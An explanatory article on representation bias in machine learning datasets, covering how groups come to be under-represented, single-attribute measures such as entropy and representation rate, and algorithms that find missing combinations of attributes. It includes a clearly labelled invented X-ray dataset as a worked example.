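# Representation bias in machine learning datasets and its assessment across many attributes at once

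## What is representation bias, and who or what can be under-represented?

A dataset has representation bias when it under-represents some part of the population on which a machine learning model built from it will be used. For example, if a hospital trains a model to read chest X-rays mostly on images of young adults, then uses it on patients of every age, the training data have a representation bias against older patients. The term comes from research on fairness in machine learning, but statisticians have long dealt with samples that differ from the population they are supposed to describe.

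### Basic terms

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of hand-written rules. Each example, or record, pairs an input, such as an X-ray image, with a label, the answer the model should give, such as "disease present". Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model can then predict labels for new inputs.

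The target population is the people or cases on which the developers intend to use the model. Suresh and Guttag (2021) call this the "use population" in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, and use "target population" for the group that the developers set out to sample. Later surveys take their definition of representation bias from that paper.

To check representation, one splits the data by a property called a sensitive attribute. Records that share a value of the attribute form a subgroup, such as women or images from one hospital. Records that share values of two or more attributes form an intersectional subgroup, such as women over 60 from one hospital.

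A subgroup's prevalence is its share of the target population, and its allocation is its share of the training data. If *K* training records include *K*<sub>g</sub> from subgroup *g*, the allocation of *g* is *K*<sub>g</sub>/*K*. Both terms follow *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which varies allocation to test its effect on a model. Doctors usually use "prevalence" to mean the proportion of people who have a disease, but here it covers everyone in the subgroup, ill or well.

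### How groups come to be missing

A dataset has representation bias only relative to a target population. Data that represent Boston well may represent Indianapolis badly, as Suresh and Guttag point out, and Boston data from thirty years ago may no longer represent Boston.

A real example of selective sampling is the collection of chest X-rays described in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). Its 377,110 images come from one Boston hospital, all from patients admitted to its emergency department between 2011 and 2016. The collection would serve a tool meant for that department in those years very well, but a tool meant for routine screening in another country would also need kinds of patient that are absent, including people well enough not to need emergency care. Such gaps are common because most developers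 work with what *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) calls "found data", meaning records that someone else collected by a process the developers do not control.

Self-selection can skew a sample even when invitations go out widely. UK Biobank, a large British health study, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% of them took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared the volunteers with census records for the same age groups and areas. In the census sample, 9.3% of people reported poor health, compared with 4.4% of the volunteers, even though the volunteers were about three and a half years older on average. White people made up 88.8% of the census sample and 94.6% of the volunteers, so people of all other ethnicities together had less than half their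 census share.

Collecting more data does not by itself remove representation bias. Chiolero (2026), in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, describes a survey of Facebook users in early 2021 that drew 250,000 responses a week and still overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the United States by 17 percentage points. An online panel that followed good survey practice came close to the official figure with about 1,000 responses a week.

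Past exclusions can leave gaps in data that later sampling cannot fill. FDA's *Gender Studies in Product Development* describes a guideline that the agency, the US drug regulator, issued in 1977. It recommended excluding women who could become pregnant from the earliest drug trials, unless they had life-threatening diseases. The aim was protective, since drugs such as thalidomide had caused birth defects. The agency reversed the recommendation in 1993. Data pooled from early trials in the intervening years are likely to include few such women.

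Representation bias differs from what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias, which remains even in perfectly sampled data because the world itself is unequal. (Shahbazi and colleagues instead count historical bias among the causes of representation bias.) The usual illustration is an image search for chief executives. Hinchliffe (2026) reports in *A record 34 women now run Fortune Global 500 companies* that women headed 6.8% of those companies. A set of 500 photographs, one per company, that included 34 women would match its population exactly. Whether an image search should reproduce that proportion depends on what the search is for, but comparing the photographs with today's chief executives will reveal no shortfall. The drug trials did have a shortfall, because women of childbearing age were among the people who would later take the drugs.

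Finally, a group may be small. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset for adults aged 18 to 40, of whom 5% are pregnant. A perfect random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 pregnant people. This matches their share of the population, but Suresh and Guttag still call it representation bias because the model has less data to learn from for this group. Shahbazi and colleagues add that pregnant people over 40 would be even scarcer.

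"Under-represented" can mean that a group has a smaller share of the dataset than of the population, or that it has too few records in absolute terms, and the two problems need different remedies. A random sample ten times as large would include about 500 pregnant people, but ten times as many UK Biobank volunteers, recruited in the same way, would presumably be as healthy and as white as the existing ones.

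A group can also be present in a dataset without being identifiable. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) set out recommendations with contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. They note that health datasets often lack adequate records of demographic attributes, and that curators merge small categories into "other" and sometimes delete patients who do not fit binary gender categories. Merging and poor recording hide a group's allocation, while deletion lowers it.

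### Label errors, measurement errors and unfair outputs

Many problems with models have causes other than who is in the data. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imagined colleagues. One trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more cases in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other trains a model to rate job applicants from their CVs, using scores that human assessors gave earlier candidates, and finds that it rarely rates women as suitable. He also adds many more women to the data, but the model does not improve, because the problem lies in the assessors' scores and the new records are labelled with the same kind of score.

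The hiring model has label errors, meaning the recorded answer is a poor stand-in for the truth. In a well-known medical case, an algorithm used the past cost of a patient's care as its label for how much care the patient needed. According to Alderman and colleagues, the algorithm systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were because the health system had historically spent too little on them.

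Less dramatic label errors are common in large datasets. Software labelled the Boston X-ray collection by searching radiologists' written reports for 14 categories of finding. Johnson and colleagues compared the software's labels with a radiologist's hand labels on 687 reports. When the software flagged pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), it was correct about 97% of the time. For "no finding" the figure was 38%, though only 30 of the reports truly belonged in that category. Adding more images labelled by the same software would enlarge every subgroup but would not reduce these error rates.

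Such errors can also affect only one group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers took several medical image datasets and relabelled as healthy a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group. They removed no images, so every group kept its allocation, and a check of representation would not have detected the mislabelling. The resulting models tended to lose accuracy for the mislabelled group on chest X-rays, but showed no statistically significant loss on skin and eye images.

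Measurement errors affect the input in a similar way. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, note that its accuracy varies across racial groups because of differences in skin. A dataset with the right proportion of every group would still contain the wrong readings. If patients with darker skin are also scarce in the data, the two problems can compound each other, because a model is less likely to detect the device's error.

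Unfair outputs are a separate problem because they are a property of the model, not the dataset. Kulkarni and Visweswaran discuss models that read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. If developers train such a model for the best average score, it may do worse for minorities even on fairly balanced data. Alday and colleagues retrained their model with an added constraint, which narrowed the differences in performance by sex, race and age but modestly reduced overall performance. They changed the training objective, so the composition of the data cannot explain the improvement.

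### Attributes of the person and of the record

Discussions of representation usually focus on demographic attributes, which are properties of the person, such as sex, age or ethnicity. But a model's input is a record of the person, and that record also has acquisition attributes, such as where and when it was made and with what equipment. Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* that representation at the level of data includes both the people recorded and the instruments and protocols used to record them.

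Alloula and colleagues apply the same definitions of allocation and prevalence to sex, to which scanner produced an image, and to whether an X-ray shows the chest from the front or from the side. In the Boston collection, about two thirds of the training images are frontal and one third lateral. A clinic that takes only lateral views would therefore be using a model trained mostly on frontal ones, regardless of who its patients were. Photographs also have acquisition attributes, such as the country they come from. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures meant to cover natural images in general, took about 45% of them from the United States and 1% from China, according to Suresh and Guttag.

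### An invented dataset

The following example is invented, and its numbers describe no real hospital or population. A developer has 10,000 chest X-rays, each from a different patient, with a label for whether a disease is present. (Real collections are messier. The Boston one has nearly six images per patient, so a group whose members have more scans gets a larger share of the images than of the patients.)

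| Attribute | Kind | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Demographic | 5,200 men; 4,800 women |
| Ethnic group | Demographic | 8,000 from A; 1,500 from B; 500 from C |
| Age | Demographic | Five age bands |
| Hospital | Acquisition | 7,000 from hospital 1; 2,500 from hospital 2; 500 from hospital 3 |
| Period of acquisition | Acquisition | Four periods |

The developer wants to use the model on a target population that is 65% A, 20% B and 15% C. Group C has a prevalence of 15% and an allocation of 5%. A random sample of 10,000 people from the target population would include about 1,500 from C, but the dataset has 500. Compared with that sample, the dataset also has about 500 fewer records from B and about 1,500 more from A.

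The table shows that group C and hospital 3 have 500 records each, but not how many women from group C have X-rays from hospital 3, which could be anywhere from zero to 500. Together, the five attributes define 2 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 360 intersectional subgroups, with an average of fewer than 28 records each.

### Two questions to keep apart

Group C's under-representation in this dataset does not necessarily mean that the model will read the group's X-rays badly. Suresh and Guttag include both under-representation and poor performance in their definition of representation bias, which occurs when the sample under-represents part of the population and the model "subsequently fails to generalize well" for it. Shahbazi and colleagues use nearly the same wording but later caution that under-representation does not necessarily lead to poor decisions. Alloula and colleagues found that a model did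 equally well on some subgroups whether or not they were in the data used for its final training. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, locate the bias in "the way we define and sample from a population" and leave performance out of their definition.

The narrower definition is more useful for assessing datasets. Under the combined definition, nobody could tell whether a dataset had representation bias before training a model on it, and the same dataset might have the bias for one model but not for another. The developer can determine whether group C is under-represented by counting records and comparing the counts with the target population. To find out whether the shortage harms the model's performance for group C, the developer would have to change the group's allocation and see whether the model's score on its X-rays changed.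 A low score alone would not be enough, since poor labels or a badly adjusted scanner at hospital 3 could also cause it.

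## How is representation measured for one attribute, and against what standard?

Calling a group under-represented requires a standard for how many records it should have. Researchers use three standards. The first is to match the target population, so that each group's share of the records equals its share of the population. The second is to give every group an equal share. The third is to include a minimum number of records from each group, whatever the proportions.

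### Where the standards conflict

Shahbazi and colleagues compare two standards, equal shares and a minimum count, using a dataset of 1,000 records of men and women. They measure equality by the representation rate, the size of the smallest group divided by that of the largest. If women are the smaller group, a rate of at least 0.8 requires at least 445 women, because 445/555 is just over 0.8. A minimum of 100 records from each sex requires only 100 women.

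Neither requirement depends on the target population. If 20% of the people on whom the model will be used are women, a matching dataset of 1,000 people would have 200 women and a representation rate of 0.25. It would meet the minimum count but not the requirement of equality. As Shahbazi and colleagues point out, no dataset can both match a skewed population and have a high representation rate.

The gap between the standards also depends on the size of the dataset. With 10,000 records, a rate of 0.8 requires 4,445 women, while the minimum count is still 100. A sample that matches the population can meet any minimum count if it is large enough, but it needs about 11,100 records to include 100 members of a group that makes up 0.9% of the population.

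In the invented X-ray dataset from the previous section, ethnic group C has 500 of the 10,000 records. In a dataset of the same size, it would have 1,500 if the groups matched their shares of the population and about 3,333 if they had equal shares. It already meets a minimum count of 100. The choice of standard also affects how much data would remain if the developer fixed the problem only by deleting records. Matching the population would leave about 3,333 records, equal shares would leave 1,500, and the minimum count would leave all 10,000.

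Matching a dataset to the population tends to give a low average error, because the cases that are common in training are also common in use. But if the population's distribution is unknown, nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents it, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes. Sampling groups equally does not require this knowledge, and *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (Borza, Estornell and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an efficient way to study disparities when the target population is unknown.

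A minimum count is meant to ensure enough data on each group to learn from. Shahbazi and colleagues mention rules of thumb of about 30 records, or 20 to 50 for each minority group, but add that the threshold should depend on the application. The figure of 30 comes from statistical theory about sample averages, so it is weak evidence about how many X-rays an image model needs.

### What a "representative sample" can mean

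The phrase "representative sample" can refer to several different standards. The statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller wrote four papers about its ambiguity in 1979 and 1980, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies their list of meanings to machine learning. A representative sample can be a miniature of the population, a sample that no selective force has distorted, a set of typical cases, or a set that includes the population's full variety. Some writers use the phrase loosely and then specify a sampling method, while others use it as praise without giving evidence.

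Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend replacing the phrase with one of three measurable concepts. "Reflection" means having the same distribution as the population. "Coverage" means including the population's variety without necessarily keeping its proportions. "Representatives" are single cases that stand for a group, such as its average member. In its strict form, coverage requires at least one record from every relevant part of the population. The concept is broader than a minimum count, however, because one measure they propose for it, Shannon entropy, is highest when the groups have equal shares.

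They also surveyed 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two leading conferences in 2021, NeurIPS (machine learning) and ICCV (computer vision). A paper could use several meanings at once.

| Meaning | NeurIPS (108 papers) | ICCV (32 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the population's variety | 61% | 84% |
| Miniature of the population | 14% | 31% |
| Asserted without justification | 9% | 6% |

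So a dataset described as representative is more likely to be varied than to have the right proportions, at least in these fields.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard then tested how much the choice matters, using census records of 195,665 working people in California. They trained simple models to predict income from samples of 31,306 people. One kind of sample was a miniature, with the correct proportions of each combination of age band, sex and race. Another favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics, to spread the sample more evenly over the range of possible people.

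The model trained on the miniature made better predictions for Californians overall. Its mean squared error was 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the spread-out sample, and almost equal to that of a model trained on five times as much data. But the spread-out sample gave smaller disparities between White people (62.2% of the records) and Native Americans (0.9%). It also did better in 41 of the 50 other places tested (49 states and Puerto Rico), with an average improvement of 4%. This makes sense, since a person who is unusual in California may be common elsewhere. A developer who is sure of the target population therefore has more reason to match it than one who expects the model to be used elsewhere.

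### Measures that compare groups with one another

The table below shows the usual measures for ethnic group in the invented dataset and, for comparison, in a dataset that matches the target population and one with equal shares. *p* is a group's allocation, *q* is its prevalence, Σ is a sum over groups, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Measure | Formula | Invented dataset (80% A, 15% B, 5% C) | Matching dataset (65%, 20%, 15%) | Equal shares |
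|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richness, *R* | Number of groups with any records | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Representation rate | Smallest *p* / largest *p* | 0.0625 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Dominance | Largest *p* | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Shannon entropy, *H* | −Σ *p* ln *p* | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Evenness | *H* / ln *R* | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Effective number of groups | e<sup>*H*</sup> | 1.85 | 2.43 | 3 |
| Allocation/prevalence for group C | *p* / *q* | 0.33 | 1 | 2.22 |
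| Total variation distance from the target | ½ Σ abs(*p* − *q*) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target | Σ *q* ln(*q*/*p*) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 |

The first six measures compare the groups only with one another, not with the target population, so equal shares always get the best possible score. The matching dataset has a representation rate of only 0.23, but this is not a flaw if the developer wants the dataset to match the population.

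Richness is easy to understand, but a group with one record counts as much as a group with thousands. Dominance gives the size of the largest group, but not how the remaining records are split among the others. The representation rate depends only on the sizes of the smallest and largest groups, so in the invented dataset it would still be 0.0625 if group B had any number of records from 500 to 8,000.

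Shannon entropy uses every group's share. It measures how uncertain the group of a randomly picked record is, and is zero if all records come from one group. Its units are hard to interpret, so ecologists often convert it to an effective number of species (here, groups), which is the number of equally sized groups that would have the same entropy. The invented dataset has three groups but is only about as diverse as one with 1.85 equal groups. In the census test, entropy for race was 1.18 in the miniature samples and 1.82 in the spread-out ones, equivalent to about 3.3 and 6.2 equal groups, out of nine racial categories.

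None of these measures depends on which groups are large and which are small. If group C had 8,000 records and group A had 500, the invented dataset would get the same scores, though it would match the target population very poorly.

Evenness can also rise when a minority is removed. It divides entropy by the highest value possible for the groups that are present, so absent groups do not lower it. Suppose the developer deletes all 500 records from group C. Evenness rises from 0.56 to 0.63, and the representation rate triples to 0.19 if it is calculated only for the remaining groups. The effective number of groups falls from 1.85 to 1.55, which better reflects the loss of a group. The developer can avoid the problem with the representation rate by fixing the list of groups in advance and counting an absent group as zero.

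### Measures that use the target population

The simplest comparison with a target population is the ratio of allocation to prevalence. For groups A, B and C in the invented dataset, it is 1.23, 0.75 and 0.33. Group C has a third of the records it would have in a dataset of the same size that matched the population. The ratio identifies which groups are underrepresented, but not whether there are enough records from each group for a model to learn from. Group C would have the same ratio with five records in a dataset of 100 as with 50,000 in a dataset of a million.

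Total variation distance combines the differences for all groups into one number. It is the smallest fraction of the records that the developer would have to replace to match the target. Here it is 0.15, so the developer would have to replace 1,500 records from group A with 500 from B and 1,000 from C.

The distance does not show how the shortfall is distributed among the groups. A dataset with 8,000 records from A, 2,000 from B and none from C would also have a distance of 0.15, because the developer would still have to replace 1,500 records. Chance also contributes to the distance in small datasets. A random sample of 100 people from this target population would have an average distance of about 0.05.

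Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, is more sensitive to groups that have nearly disappeared. It averages the logarithm of *q*/*p*, weighting each group by its prevalence. For the invented dataset it is 0.09, and if group C were missing it would be infinite. It is therefore useful for detecting absent groups but awkward for ranking datasets, since all those with an absent group tie at infinity. Swapping *p* and *q* in the formula changes the invented dataset's value to 0.07, so a published value is hard to interpret without knowing which direction was used.

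*DSAP* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) uses one measure, the Renkonen similarity index, to compare a dataset with another dataset, a real population or an ideal population with equal shares. The index equals one minus the total variation distance. Ecologists use it to compare the species at different sites, and archaeologists use an equivalent measure to put sites in chronological order by the kinds of artefact found there. The invented dataset has a similarity of 0.85 to its target population but only 0.53 to equal shares.

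The choice of reference is easy to miss in a paper's results. Borza and colleagues define representativeness by the distance between a dataset's demographic averages and a target the data collector chooses. In their tests of sampling methods, they set the target to 50% for every attribute, so "representative" meant balanced, regardless of the population's makeup.

### A comparison of 20 facial-expression datasets

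Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, tested which of these measures give different results on real data. They used datasets for facial-expression recognition, in which a model labels a photograph of a face with an emotion such as "happy" or "angry". From 55 datasets, they kept 20 that were available, used real faces and had labels for the same six basic emotions. The smallest had 210 photographs taken in a laboratory, and the largest had 291,652 images from the internet.

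Few of the datasets recorded the demographics of the people pictured, so the researchers used another model to estimate apparent gender (two groups), race (seven) and age (nine). Errors in these estimates could affect all the results below.

They calculated the measures in the table that need no target population, along with several variants, including the Simpson index (the probability that two randomly chosen records belong to the same group). They then ranked the datasets by each measure and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

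Most of the measures gave similar rankings. Leaving out richness and the representation rate, the correlations were mostly above 0.71 and averaged 0.88. Entropy and the effective number of groups always give the same ranking, because one is calculated from the other. Dominance correlated surprisingly well with entropy, the effective number and the Simpson variants (between 0.85 and 0.96), given that it uses only the largest group's share.

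Richness agreed little with the other measures, partly because a single image from a missing group is enough to change it. The representation rate was unreliable because a dataset with only one group gets a perfect score of 1. That group is both the largest and the smallest present. JAFFE, a set of 213 photographs of ten Japanese women, therefore received a perfect score for gender, and three other laboratory datasets received perfect scores for race in the same way. For datasets with several racial or age groups, the rate was usually close to zero and did little to distinguish them.

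Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend reporting the effective number of groups together with evenness. If richness and evenness are unlikely to diverge much, they suggest dominance alone as a shorter summary. This advice is reasonable for ranking datasets by diversity, but the measures were found to be redundant in these 20 datasets and may not be elsewhere. Evenness and the effective number can move in opposite directions when a group disappears, as they did when the developer deleted group C.

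On the recommended measures, most datasets were close to equal for gender, less equal for age and least equal for race. Images from internet searches were generally the most diverse, and laboratory collections the least. Even in the three most balanced internet datasets, racial diversity was equivalent to as few as about 3.6 equally sized groups out of seven, and age diversity to as few as 5.7 out of nine.

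These results measure how far the datasets are from equal shares. They do not show that any group is under-represented relative to a particular target population. JAFFE gets the worst possible gender score because it contains no men, but it was not meant to be a general machine learning dataset. It would be a poor source for a model meant for everyone, though the lack of men would not matter in a study of Japanese women.

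For AffectNet, one of the 20, the standards give very different results. *Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 192,528 of AffectNet's 282,853 training images, or 68%, show White faces, while the smallest of the seven groups, Southeast Asian, has 4,004. The representation rate is therefore 0.02, and the effective number of groups is about 3.2. Yet every group would pass a minimum count of 100, or even 1,000.

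For their experiments, the researchers made a version of AffectNet with equal shares of each racial group within every emotion. They had to leave out two of the seven groups, Indian and Southeast Asian, because these had too few images for some emotions. For "disgust", there were only 48 Southeast Asian faces. The balanced version had 74,550 images, about a quarter of the original, and it scores perfectly on evenness despite the missing groups.

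A dataset can also score well overall on an attribute even when that attribute is associated with the label. *Less can be more* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2024) reports that AffectNet is 50.5% female overall, but women make up 28% of the faces labelled "angry" and 60% of those labelled "happy".

### How age bands and dates change the results

All the measures in the table need separate groups, but age and date are continuous, so they have to be divided into bands. The choice of bands can change every result.

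Suppose the people in the invented dataset have the following ages.

| Age | Records | Share of target population |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 1,100 | 16% |
| 35–49 | 2,500 | 20% |
| 50–64 | 3,400 | 29% |
| 65–79 | 2,700 | 23% |
| 80 and over | 300 | 12% |

Now suppose the developer merges the two youngest bands and the two oldest, which leaves three bands: 18–49, 50–64, and 65 and over.

| Measure | Five bands | Three bands |
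|---|---|---|
| Smallest count | 300 | 3,000 |
| Representation rate | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Dominance | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| Evenness | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Effective number of groups | 4.12 of 5 | 2.99 of 3 |
| Allocation/prevalence for the oldest band | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Total variation distance | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With three age bands, the dataset looks almost perfectly balanced and close to its target population, and it passes the 0.8 threshold for the representation rate. But people aged 80 and over have only a quarter of the records they would have in a dataset that matched that population.

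Merging groups never increases richness, entropy or either measure of distance from the target, and never reduces the smallest count. Evenness and the representation rate can rise or fall. For ethnicity, merging groups B and C would raise the representation rate from 0.0625 to 0.25, while merging A and B would lower it to about 0.05.

Very narrow age bands can fail a minimum count even when the wider group passes it. If the 300 oldest people were spread evenly over 15 single years of age, each year would have only 20 records and would fail a minimum count of 30. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used only three age bands in their census test, with boundaries at 33 and 66, because they also divided people by two sexes and nine racial categories and wanted to avoid groups that were too small. Their sampling method fixed the proportion of people over 66 but left the proportion over 80 to chance.

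Bands also discard the order of the values. Total variation distance treats replacing 79-year-olds with 81-year-olds the same as replacing them with 20-year-olds, if each swap crosses a boundary. The earth mover's distance needs no bands. It is the average amount by which one would have to shift the values in one distribution to turn it into the other. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used it to compare weekly working hours in their samples with those in the census. The distance was 0.07 hours for the miniature and 3.7 hours for the spread-out sample. This measure works for age, hours and dates, but not for ethnicity, because ethnic groups have no natural distance between them.

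Choosing the boundaries from the data can make the measures of equality meaningless. Suppose the four acquisition periods in the invented dataset each last two years and contain 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 X-rays. The representation rate is 0.25 and the effective number of periods is 3.6. If the developer moves the boundaries so that each period contains 2,500 X-rays, the rate becomes 1 and the effective number becomes 4, although the images are the same. Any set of dates would get perfect scores if divided this way.

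Dates are also difficult to compare with a target population. A model that goes into use next year will be used on no X-rays from any of the four periods, so each period has a prevalence of zero in the target population and its ratio of allocation to prevalence is undefined. The total variation distance is 1 however recent the dataset's images are. The developer can instead set a minimum count for recent images, but must then decide how recent they need to be.

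## How are missing combinations of attributes found?

A dataset can have enough women, enough people over 80 and enough patients from each hospital, yet contain no women over 80 from one of those hospitals. Measures that treat one attribute at a time cannot detect this gap. Finding it requires counting the records with each combination of values, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of attributes.

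### Gaps that separate tables hide

In the best-known example, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined IJB-A, a collection of face images that a US government agency released for testing face recognition. They labelled its 500 people by sex and skin type. Women made up 24.6% and darker-skinned people 20.4%. From those two figures alone, the number of darker-skinned women could be anything from zero to 102, but the collection had 22, or 4.4% of the total.

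If sex and skin type were unrelated in IJB-A, the dataset would contain about 25 darker-skinned women. Most of the shortage therefore comes from multiplying the small shares of women and darker-skinned people, and could arise without anyone excluding darker-skinned women in particular. Almost any combination of minority values is rare for the same reason.

Buolamwini and Gebru then assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries, 21.3% of them darker-skinned women, and tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Both image collections were for testing, so the results do not show what data the companies used for training. A test set needs enough people in each combination of attributes, because with only 22 darker-skinned women, a single mistake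 changes the error rate by 4.5 percentage points. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) reports that five face-analysis systems were all less accurate at predicting gender for women from the Global South than for women from the Global North.

A dataset can be perfectly balanced on every attribute and still lack whole subgroups. For example, a dataset of 500 black men and 500 white women has a representation rate of 1 for both sex and race, but contains no black women or white men. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a similar pattern in a model's decisions, which they call "fairness gerrymandering". Their imaginary classifier gives a positive label only to black men and white women. If sex and race are independent and evenly split, half of each sex and half of each race get a positive label, but no black woman or white man does.

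### Counting the combinations

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) treats missing combinations as a counting problem. Its basic unit is the pattern, which specifies values for some attributes and leaves the others open. In the invented X-ray dataset, the pattern "women from hospital 3" specifies two of the five attributes.

The dataset's five attributes define 360 full combinations. A pattern can also leave any attribute open, so each attribute has one more option than it has values. That makes three options for sex, six for age band, four each for ethnic group and hospital, and five for period, which gives 3 × 6 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 1,440 patterns.

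| Attributes specified | Patterns | Average records per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 17 | 2,941 |
| 2 | 113 | 885 |
| 3 | 367 | 272 |
| 4 | 582 | 86 |
| 5 | 360 | 28 |

If the developer wants at least 30 records in every pattern, the 360 full combinations would need 10,800 records. With 10,000 records, at least 27 of those combinations would fall short, however the records were distributed.

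Each further attribute multiplies the number of combinations and patterns. Adding scanner model as an attribute with four values would raise the number of full combinations to 1,440 and the number of patterns to 7,200. Ten attributes of five values each produce about 60 million patterns.

### Maximal uncovered patterns

A record matches a pattern if it has every value the pattern specifies. A pattern is covered if the number of matching records is at least a chosen minimum, and uncovered otherwise. (Asudeh and colleagues use "coverage" for the number of matching records itself.)

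A parent of a pattern is the same pattern with one condition removed. "Women from hospital 3" has two parents, "women" and "hospital 3". Because a parent has fewer conditions, at least as many records match it. So if a pattern is uncovered, every more specific version of it is uncovered too.

A maximal uncovered pattern is an uncovered pattern whose parents are all covered, which makes it the most general description of a gap. A pattern *P* is maximal uncovered if cov(*P*) < τ and cov(*P*′) ≥ τ for every parent *P*′, where cov(*P*) is the number of records that match *P* and τ is the minimum number required for coverage.

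Suppose that the records in the invented dataset have the following distribution, and that the minimum is 30.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5,472 | 2,100 | 428 | 8,000 |
| Group B | 1,080 | 388 | 32 | 1,500 |
| Group C | 448 | 12 | 40 | 500 |
| Total | 7,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Group C has 500 records and hospital 2 has 2,500, so both are covered. But only 12 records are from group C at hospital 2, compared with about 125 expected if ethnic group and hospital were unrelated. The pair is therefore a maximal uncovered pattern. None of its 89 more specific versions, such as "women from group C at hospital 2", can have more than 12 records, so a single entry in the developer's report accounts for all 90 patterns.

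Other gaps appear only when three attributes are combined. Group C has 40 records from hospital 3, which is enough, but if 25 are from men and 15 from women, neither sex has enough. If all the other pairs involved are covered, these two three-attribute combinations are separate maximal uncovered patterns.

Even this shortened list can be long. Asudeh and colleagues took 1,000 property listings from the rental site Airbnb, with 13 attributes and a minimum of 50 listings per combination, and found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns. Only one specified a single attribute and fewer than 40 specified two, while most specified five or six. They suggest concentrating on the general patterns, arguing that a lack of black men in a dataset is more serious than a lack of single black men over 60.

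They summarise a dataset by its maximum covered level, the largest number of attributes for which every combination up to that size is covered. For the invented dataset it is 1, because at least one pair is uncovered. However, the number of attributes in a pattern is only a rough guide to its importance, because a pattern with three common values may describe more of the target population than one with two rare values.

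### Three ways to search

The simplest method is to count the records for every pattern and then discard any uncovered pattern that has an uncovered parent. This is easy with 1,440 patterns but impractical with billions. Asudeh and colleagues propose three algorithms that avoid much of the counting.

The top-down algorithm, Pattern-Breaker, starts with the pattern that specifies no values, which matches all 10,000 records. It then checks single values, pairs, and so on. If a pattern is covered, the algorithm checks more specific versions of it. If a pattern is uncovered and all its parents are covered, the algorithm marks it as maximal and skips its more specific versions. In the invented dataset, it would count 12 records for group C at hospital 2, mark the pair as maximal, and never count its 89 more specific versions.

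A pattern with several parents could be generated several times, so the algorithm puts the attributes in a fixed order and fills in only those that come after the last one already specified. If sex comes before hospital, the algorithm generates "women from hospital 3" from "women" but not from "hospital 3". The top-down search has to work through the covered patterns first, so it must check most of the patterns if the only gaps are in very specific combinations.

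Pattern-Combiner works from the bottom up. It counts the records in each of the 360 full combinations once, then combines the uncovered ones into more general patterns by adding their counts. For example, the number of women over 80 from group C at hospital 2 is the sum of the numbers for the four periods, so the algorithm does not have to reread the records. Once a pattern reaches the minimum, every more general version of it must also be covered, so the algorithm does not generalize it further.

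All 40 full combinations within group C at hospital 2 are uncovered. The bottom-up search would keep combining them until it reached the pair itself, which has 12 records. The pair's parents are both covered, with 500 and 2,500 records, so the pair is maximal. This search is quick if most full combinations are covered, but slow if many are uncovered.

DeepDiver combines the two directions. It follows one path down until it reaches an uncovered pattern, perhaps from "women" to "women from group C" to "women from group C at hospital 2". This last pattern might have five records, but it is not maximal, because its parent "group C at hospital 2" is also uncovered. The algorithm moves up to that parent and continues until it reaches an uncovered pattern whose parents are all covered.

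Finding a maximal uncovered pattern early lets DeepDiver rule out all more general patterns, because they are covered, and all more specific ones, because they are uncovered but not maximal. The algorithm then searches the remaining patterns.

### How long the search takes

No algorithm can be fast on every dataset, because the list of maximal uncovered patterns can itself be enormous. Asudeh and colleagues prove this with an artificial dataset that has as many yes/no attributes as records, and in which each record has "yes" for a different attribute. With 20 records, 20 attributes and a minimum of 11, there are 184,776 maximal uncovered patterns. (Their printed lower bound of 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns for *n* attributes is too high, but the number does grow exponentially.)

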